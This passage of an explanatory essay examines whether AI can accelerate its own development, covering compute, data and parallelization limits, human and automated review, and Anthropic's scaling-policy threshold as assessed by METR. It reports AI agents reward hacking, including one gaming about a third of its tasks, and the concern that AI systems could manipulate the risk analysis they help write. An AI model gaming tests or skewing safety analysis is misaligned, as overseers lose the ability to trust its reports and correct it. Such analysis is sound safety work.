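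After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 means that the agent had made the training about 1.2 per cent faster by the point where a person became better value for money. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR reran the programs. METR concluded that agents working alone would not dramatically speed up progress on this problem.

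The estimate of human costs is rough. METR's set-up wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks a cheaper set-up would probably not have raised the largest improvement the agents could find. The study also does not cover people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens. A mixed team could do well even if the agents stop finding improvements, because people can take over then.

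The best reply is that each new model can find improvements that were too hard for earlier ones. According to METR's (2026) analysis of ability metrics, new models tend to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that agents of the GPT-5 period stalled as they used more computing power, while people kept completing longer tasks when given more time. Those agents are now several generations old. According to The Decoder, METR's study also left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26 per cent fewer steps. A plateau for one model therefore slows the feedback only if the next model's plateau is not much higher.

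People may also have already found most of the worthwhile improvements. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Dario Amodei's statement that laboratories make their algorithms about four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain could be fortyfold if there is plenty left to find. The essay describes a fortyfold gain as unlikely and suggests that automation might only double the gain to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

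### Work that has to happen in order

Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but doubling a research staff may add nothing if the new researchers only repeat the others' discoveries. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overlook how severe this problem could become. They allow for extra researchers being less productive than the first ones, but still assume that enough of them could make technology advance at any speed.

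Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each based on the result of the last. Each takes four days of computing and six days of human analysis, so the project takes 100 days. If AI makes the analysis instant, the project still takes 40 days. A million more agents could run other projects alongside it, but they couldn't finish this one sooner. Only faster chips, shorter experiments or fewer steps would reduce the time further.

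Agents also have to combine what they learn and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as the software that coordinates Anthropic's teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI research labour grows, it doesn't limit the feedback. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

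Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell expects a large initial gain, because AI researchers can share code, records and even identical memories without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies could train their agents to think more differently from one another, and individual agents could become better researchers, which would speed up a project without adding more agents. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply multiply the number of AI researchers, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop.

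### Data

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, some of the gains that researchers credit to better methods came from better training data, and AI agents can't produce all of that data by reasoning alone.

In Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the argument covers two kinds of data. Companies filter the text they use in the first stage of training, which seems to give a one-time boost, because they need to remove bad text only once. They also spend heavily on data for later training, such as practice tasks. AI can help create this later data, so a shortage of it may ease as models improve.

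Other estimates give data a smaller role. Gundlach and colleagues found published estimates of at most a threefold gain from better data selection, but consider them highly uncertain. Anson Ho and others argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress consists of learning more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

How much a shortage of data limits AI probably varies a lot between subjects. An agent can write a million programming exercises and run tests to check the answers. It can't do the same for robots that need recordings of people doing physical work, or for an insurer that learns only after several years whether a repair lasted. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow the spread of AI's abilities to other work than to slow AI's work on its own code.

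### Research judgment

Choosing what to try could hold back AI research, as a handler's decisions can hold back claims work. The limit on chips makes this worse. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and one in five succeeds when people choose them but only one in twenty when AI does (invented figures). People would get 20 successes a month and AI would get 5, and running more agents wouldn't help because the chips would already be in use. With unlimited chips, AI could make up for its poor choices by running four times as many experiments.

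Nathan Lambert builds a broader case on problems like this. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written in March 2026, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He has three main reasons:

- Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.
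- Extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day.
- People will keep arguing over who gets the chips. Lambert considers this a minor source of friction, but one that better models won't remove.

He also recalls that people were enthusiastic during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked. That comparison is weaker now because AutoML could search only among options that people had defined, while current agents write and test their own. His argument about scores is stronger, because a laboratory needs a model that people find useful, and a better test score doesn't guarantee one.

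METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled is consistent with Lambert's forecast. He expected a big step in 2026, and if the pace doubles once and then holds steady, progress still follows a straight line, but a steeper one. A second doubling in 2027 without a similar increase in chips would be evidence against his forecast.

The main evidence that AI's judgment is improving is Anthropic's test of moments when its researchers had gone wrong. A newer Claude model proposed the better next step more often than an older one. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. But a promising idea may still fail when tested, and a 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. METR cites a survey of 18 people from Anthropic's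 report on Mythos Preview. Four of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the recent trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining decisions are about as easy to delegate as the earlier ones. Laboratories have good reason to delegate the easy ones first, so the trend could slow even if models keep improving at the same rate.

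### Fast progress on tasks with a score

AI could get past all these limits in its own development and still improve slowly at other work, because the feedback needs only the narrow abilities that produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these abilities may become less closely linked to the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy.

In the next table, again with invented figures, algorithmic efficiency doubles faster and faster, but each doubling adds less to AI's ability to do other work.

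| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes | Improvement in other work | Improvement per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12% | 1% |
| Second | 6 months | 6% | 1% |
| Third | 3 months | 3% | 1% |

Anyone measuring the algorithms would see a dramatic acceleration, while an insurer using the models would see steady progress, or a slowdown if the improvement in other work shrank even faster. Broad abilities would accelerate too only if the feedback were strong enough to make up for the weakening link between better algorithms and improvement in other work.

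The link may weaken because agents learn best on tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, which it can't do for negotiations with an angry customer. Even in programming, test scores can overstate how useful agents are, because maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the tests. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. An acceleration limited to a narrow range of tasks could explain this, but so could slow adoption.

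Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover how to make models learn from a few examples while they work. Such a model could learn claims handling on the job, without a large collection of old claims, so the shortage of data for that kind of work would matter much less.

### Which limits has METR found?

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI development at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, it also found no strong diminishing returns. METR had access to internal data, so it was well placed to notice a shortage of chips or falling returns to research. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined each one.

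The finding also applies to a company that was rapidly buying chips. Even if labour and chips were strict complements, Anthropic could keep increasing both without a visible bottleneck until the chips stopped arriving. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about judgment and broad abilities.

Experiments could test each limit more directly. Cunningham and colleagues, Trammell and METR have proposed several of those in the table.

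| Possible limit | Experiment | Result that would confirm the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for experiments | Give research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and chips | Extra labour adds little without extra chips |
| Training compute | Measure the gain from new algorithms at several sizes of training run | Gains are much smaller in smaller runs |
| Improvements within agents' reach | Compare agents, people and mixed teams at rising budgets, and repeat with each new model | New models stall at about the same point as old ones |
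| Work in parallel | Give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time | Additional agents mostly repeat each other's work |
| Data | Let some agents change only the training method, and others create training data too | Agents that can't create data make little progress |
| Research judgment | Let people choose the experiments in some projects and AI in others, with equal chips | AI's projects produce fewer useful results |
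| Narrow abilities | Follow the same models on scored tests and on real work without a score | The gap between the two keeps growing |

Experiments with labour and chips are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to ask about. If labour and chips are equally important, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 when the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, by 1.41 when it is 1, and by 1.47 when it is 2.58. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish these values. With ten times the labour, the multipliers would be 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, which are far enough apart for even a rough guess to be useful.

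## Can people keep checking AI research as it speeds up?

When AI produces research faster than people can review it, a laboratory must slow down to the speed of its reviewers, let AI review the research, or leave some decisions unreviewed.

### What each option costs

Suppose a laboratory used to accept 100 changes to its code a day, and people read all of them. One change in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and a human reviewer catches 80 per cent of those (all figures are invented). AI then raises output to 800 changes a day, but people can still read only 100.

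| What the laboratory does | Changes accepted per day | Serious mistakes accepted per day |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only what people have read | 100 | 0.2 |
| Lets AI review everything, and the AI catches 80% of mistakes | 800 | 1.6 |
| Lets AI review everything, and the AI catches a third of mistakes | 800 | 5.3 |
| Has people read 100 changes at random and accepts the rest unread | 800 | 7.2 |

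A laboratory that has people review every change gains nothing from the faster coding. If it accepts most changes unread, it does eight times as much work but lets through 36 times as many mistakes. If half of the mistakes are in the 100 riskiest changes and people choose those to read, 4.8 mistakes get through instead of 7.2.

If AI reviewers check the work, the result depends on how many mistakes they catch. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer may catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

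Mistakes can also last longer in AI research than in other software work. Engineers can repair a broken website within hours, but a flaw in training data may pass into a new model, which then writes and reviews later work. People who stop reading the work may lose the ability to review it. Anthropic quoted one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

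Faster coding also creates more results to interpret, and somebody still has to decide which ones to believe. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

Google seems to have kept people involved in most of its code changes. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that AI writes over 75 per cent of the company's production code, but only 11.9 per cent of code changes involve very little human interaction. That interaction may be instructions rather than checking, so the figure doesn't measure how much time review takes.

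### What the "RSI Tax" measures

Huxiu also reports that verification accounts for 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the "RSI Tax" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The original paper, *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), measures something narrower than the share of research effort that goes into review, and no person reviews anything in it.

The three researchers, from Peking University, gave AI agents two series of tasks, one of 105 changes to seven software projects and one of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent ran on one of two language models, which stayed the same throughout. Between tasks, the agents could improve their notes, their skills or their harness, the program around the model that controls its instructions and tools. Zhang and colleagues scored each task before an agent could learn from it, so an improvement counted only if it helped with later tasks.

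They then counted the tokens. The RSI Tax is the number used to improve the agent rather than to do the tasks. Verification means rerunning old and new versions of the agent on recently completed tasks to see which does better. It uses a lot of tokens because each update may involve several versions, and each version must attempt several tasks.

The next table covers the three methods behind the reported range. The last column, calculated from the paper's totals, includes the tokens used to do the tasks.

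| Method | What it improves | Verification as a share of the RSI Tax | Verification as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | The harness | 74.8% | 48% |
| EvoSkill | Skills | 78.1% | 54% |
| RRSI | The harness | 93.6% | 61% |

Checking therefore used at least about half of the tokens, but much of it may have been unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method. The agent keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens and revises it after failures, without testing the new version. This method was at least as accurate as the other three on both series of tasks and with both models, and it used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens on average.

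The differences in accuracy were sometimes tiny. In one comparison, the simple method beat Meta-Harness by one task out of 89. The study also used only one order of tasks, so it doesn't prove that notes are better, but it does show that extensive verification doesn't guarantee a better agent. Even the simple method needed some checking, since it relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify failed tasks. Laboratories doing open-ended research often have no such tests.

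The percentages also depend on how Zhang and colleagues set up the comparison. They adapted EvoSkill to a changing set of tasks, which meant repeatedly testing old versions. In one case this took 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for doing all 89 tasks. They counted tokens rather than money, and suppliers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes. For Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, about 98 per cent of the RSI Tax was text that the model read.

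The study is still relevant to laboratories that hope AI will remove the review bottleneck. Automated checking saves people's time but uses computing power that could have run other experiments, so laboratories are under pressure to do less of it. Huxiu describes one attempt, a coding agent called ELITE, which combines ideas from several versions by reading their code instead of testing each version on tasks. ELITE reached 85.6 per cent on a programming benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does test each version, reached 86.7 per cent but took about nine times as long. Skipping those tests lowered the score by only about one point, but the researchers needed outside tests to find that out.

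Results are easier to check in some fields than in others. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that researchers tended to build fewer improvement loops in fields where results are harder to verify (a correlation of −0.75). It concludes that verification, rather than AI's capability, determines where self-improvement can happen. Part of the correlation may exist because AI researchers prefer working on software. But if the conclusion is right, automated review will spread first through work that tests can score, and people will be left with the decisions that are hardest to check.

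### Better scores without better work

An automated check can also fail because the system learns to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. A coding agent that keeps practising on the same problems may pick up their peculiarities or exploit weaknesses in how the tests run (known as reward hacking). Its score rises, but it may get no better at other work, or even get worse.

Hidden tests, which an AI agent doesn't practise on, can show how much of its improvement carries over to new problems. Suppose an agent's score rises from 60 to 80 per cent on the tests it practises on, but only from 60 to 65 per cent on the hidden tests. Three-quarters of the 20-point gain then doesn't carry over.

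Huxiu reports on AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own program. It kept or rejected changes based on their results on hidden tests, and made seven improvements over eight days. On a separate group of tasks, its rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent. That is a large reduction, but a system that games about a third of its tasks still needs close supervision. The improvements also changed how the agent searched and what it remembered, so the hidden tests may not account for the whole reduction.

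RRSI, the method with the highest verification share, is designed to prevent the problem earlier. It limits how much the agent can change at once, and a critic looks for changes that seem tailored to a particular benchmark. Compared with a version without these restraints, it gained up to 6 percentage points on the tasks it practised on and up to 4.3 on other benchmarks, so at least some of the improvement carried over. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, however, one RRSI agent solved 61.8 per cent of the command-line tasks, while an agent that never changed solved 66.3 per cent.

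Hidden tests also become less useful each time a laboratory uses them to choose a winner. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 versions of an agent on 100 hidden tasks, and every version has a 60 per cent chance of solving each one. By luck alone, the best version will score about 72 per cent. To discover that nothing has improved, the laboratory needs a second hidden test that played no part in the choice, so someone has to keep producing new tests.

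The same difficulty affects the use of AI for safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained models to improve their scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deceiving users. Scores improved for all ten, and the models did not become less capable. If this works more generally, safety research could keep pace with other AI research. But Anthropic says that measuring whether such research has succeeded is enormously challenging, and that these benchmarks measure common failures. A model with better scores may be safer but could still fail in ways that nobody has tested.

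### When does faster research become a risk?

A company could decide case by case whether its research is moving too fast for its safeguards, but it would be deciding under commercial pressure. Anthropic has tried to define the point in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research, which the company would reach in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
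- Its AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause.

For the second test, Anthropic has to compare the new pace both with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Faster progress that comes only from hiring or buying chips doesn't count.

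If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain, so if training compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold.

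Anthropic is concerned that such a pace could bring other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before safeguards are ready. By then, AI may also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so under the policy, reviewers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated that analysis. This seems to me the best reason to keep people involved in at least some of the checking, even if AI reviewers catch more bugs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of risks from its own models.

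The policy's planned safeguards include stronger security, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and check the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It calls this "eyes on everything", and AI would do most of the checking.

Reaching the threshold doesn't automatically stop research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The version released in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

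### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but its evidence was thin. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its review. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before full automation. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

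The August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while catastrophic risks are still low. METR also suggested that the public report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as roughly twofold instead of less than twofold.

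An exact threshold is hard to apply when the measurement is so uncertain. METR's estimates of the change in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. A company could instead estimate the probability that it has crossed the threshold. If missing a crossing would do four times as much harm as a false alarm (an invented ratio), the company should act once that probability exceeds 20 per cent. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

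Cotra goes further than METR and argues that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold. She also reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The evidence is not conclusive, because METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier sustained pace. One Anthropic researcher also told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, though METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

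Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He thinks AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

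Outside review is also slow compared with the research. METR published its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the period the report covered. Anthropic, working at twice its old pace, would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 32 weeks. METR's companion assessment covered October, so outsiders can work faster when a company gives them current data.

A company can also change its threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to modify a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He would rather they kept to it anyway. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April after readers asked for clarification, and said the change did not significantly affect the substance. We can properly test Mowshowitz's prediction only if Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold.

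### Should anyone limit the pace?

Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that it would probably go very badly. He wants AI companies to stop or governments to stop them, and he wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. His forecast depends on the acceleration continuing to compound, which METR's finding of a doubling doesn't establish. But people who doubt the forecast could still want more time for review, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong.

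Anthropic favours a slowdown if other developers join in. In June, Fortune (2026) described it as urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in an article by the Council on Foreign Relations, was more conditional. It said that slowing development "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. The article argues that Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

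Anthropic argues that if one company slowed down alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. A company that fell behind would also be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. This argument is strongest when the race is close. A laboratory with a six-month lead could spend three months on review and still be ahead, unless a rival made more than six months' worth of progress in that time. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down.

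An agreement would therefore need a way to check compliance. Regulators can count chips more easily than ideas, which is one advantage of Tadepalli's suggestion to restrict research compute.

Delay also harms people who would benefit from better AI. Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare. It also reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. A later release would have left defenders unaware of them for longer. But repairing the flaws then became the bottleneck. When people have to act on AI's discoveries before anyone benefits, slowing the discoveries may delay the benefits less than one would expect.

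Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI keeps improving at twice the old rate, companies would by then have made as much progress as used to take three years.

To enforce a limit on the pace, the government would also have to measure it, and METR's range of estimates shows how hard that is even with access to internal data. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could help. It might be easier to enforce a rule that people must review certain decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Inspectors would then have to check whether the reviews were real, for example by planting flawed proposals.
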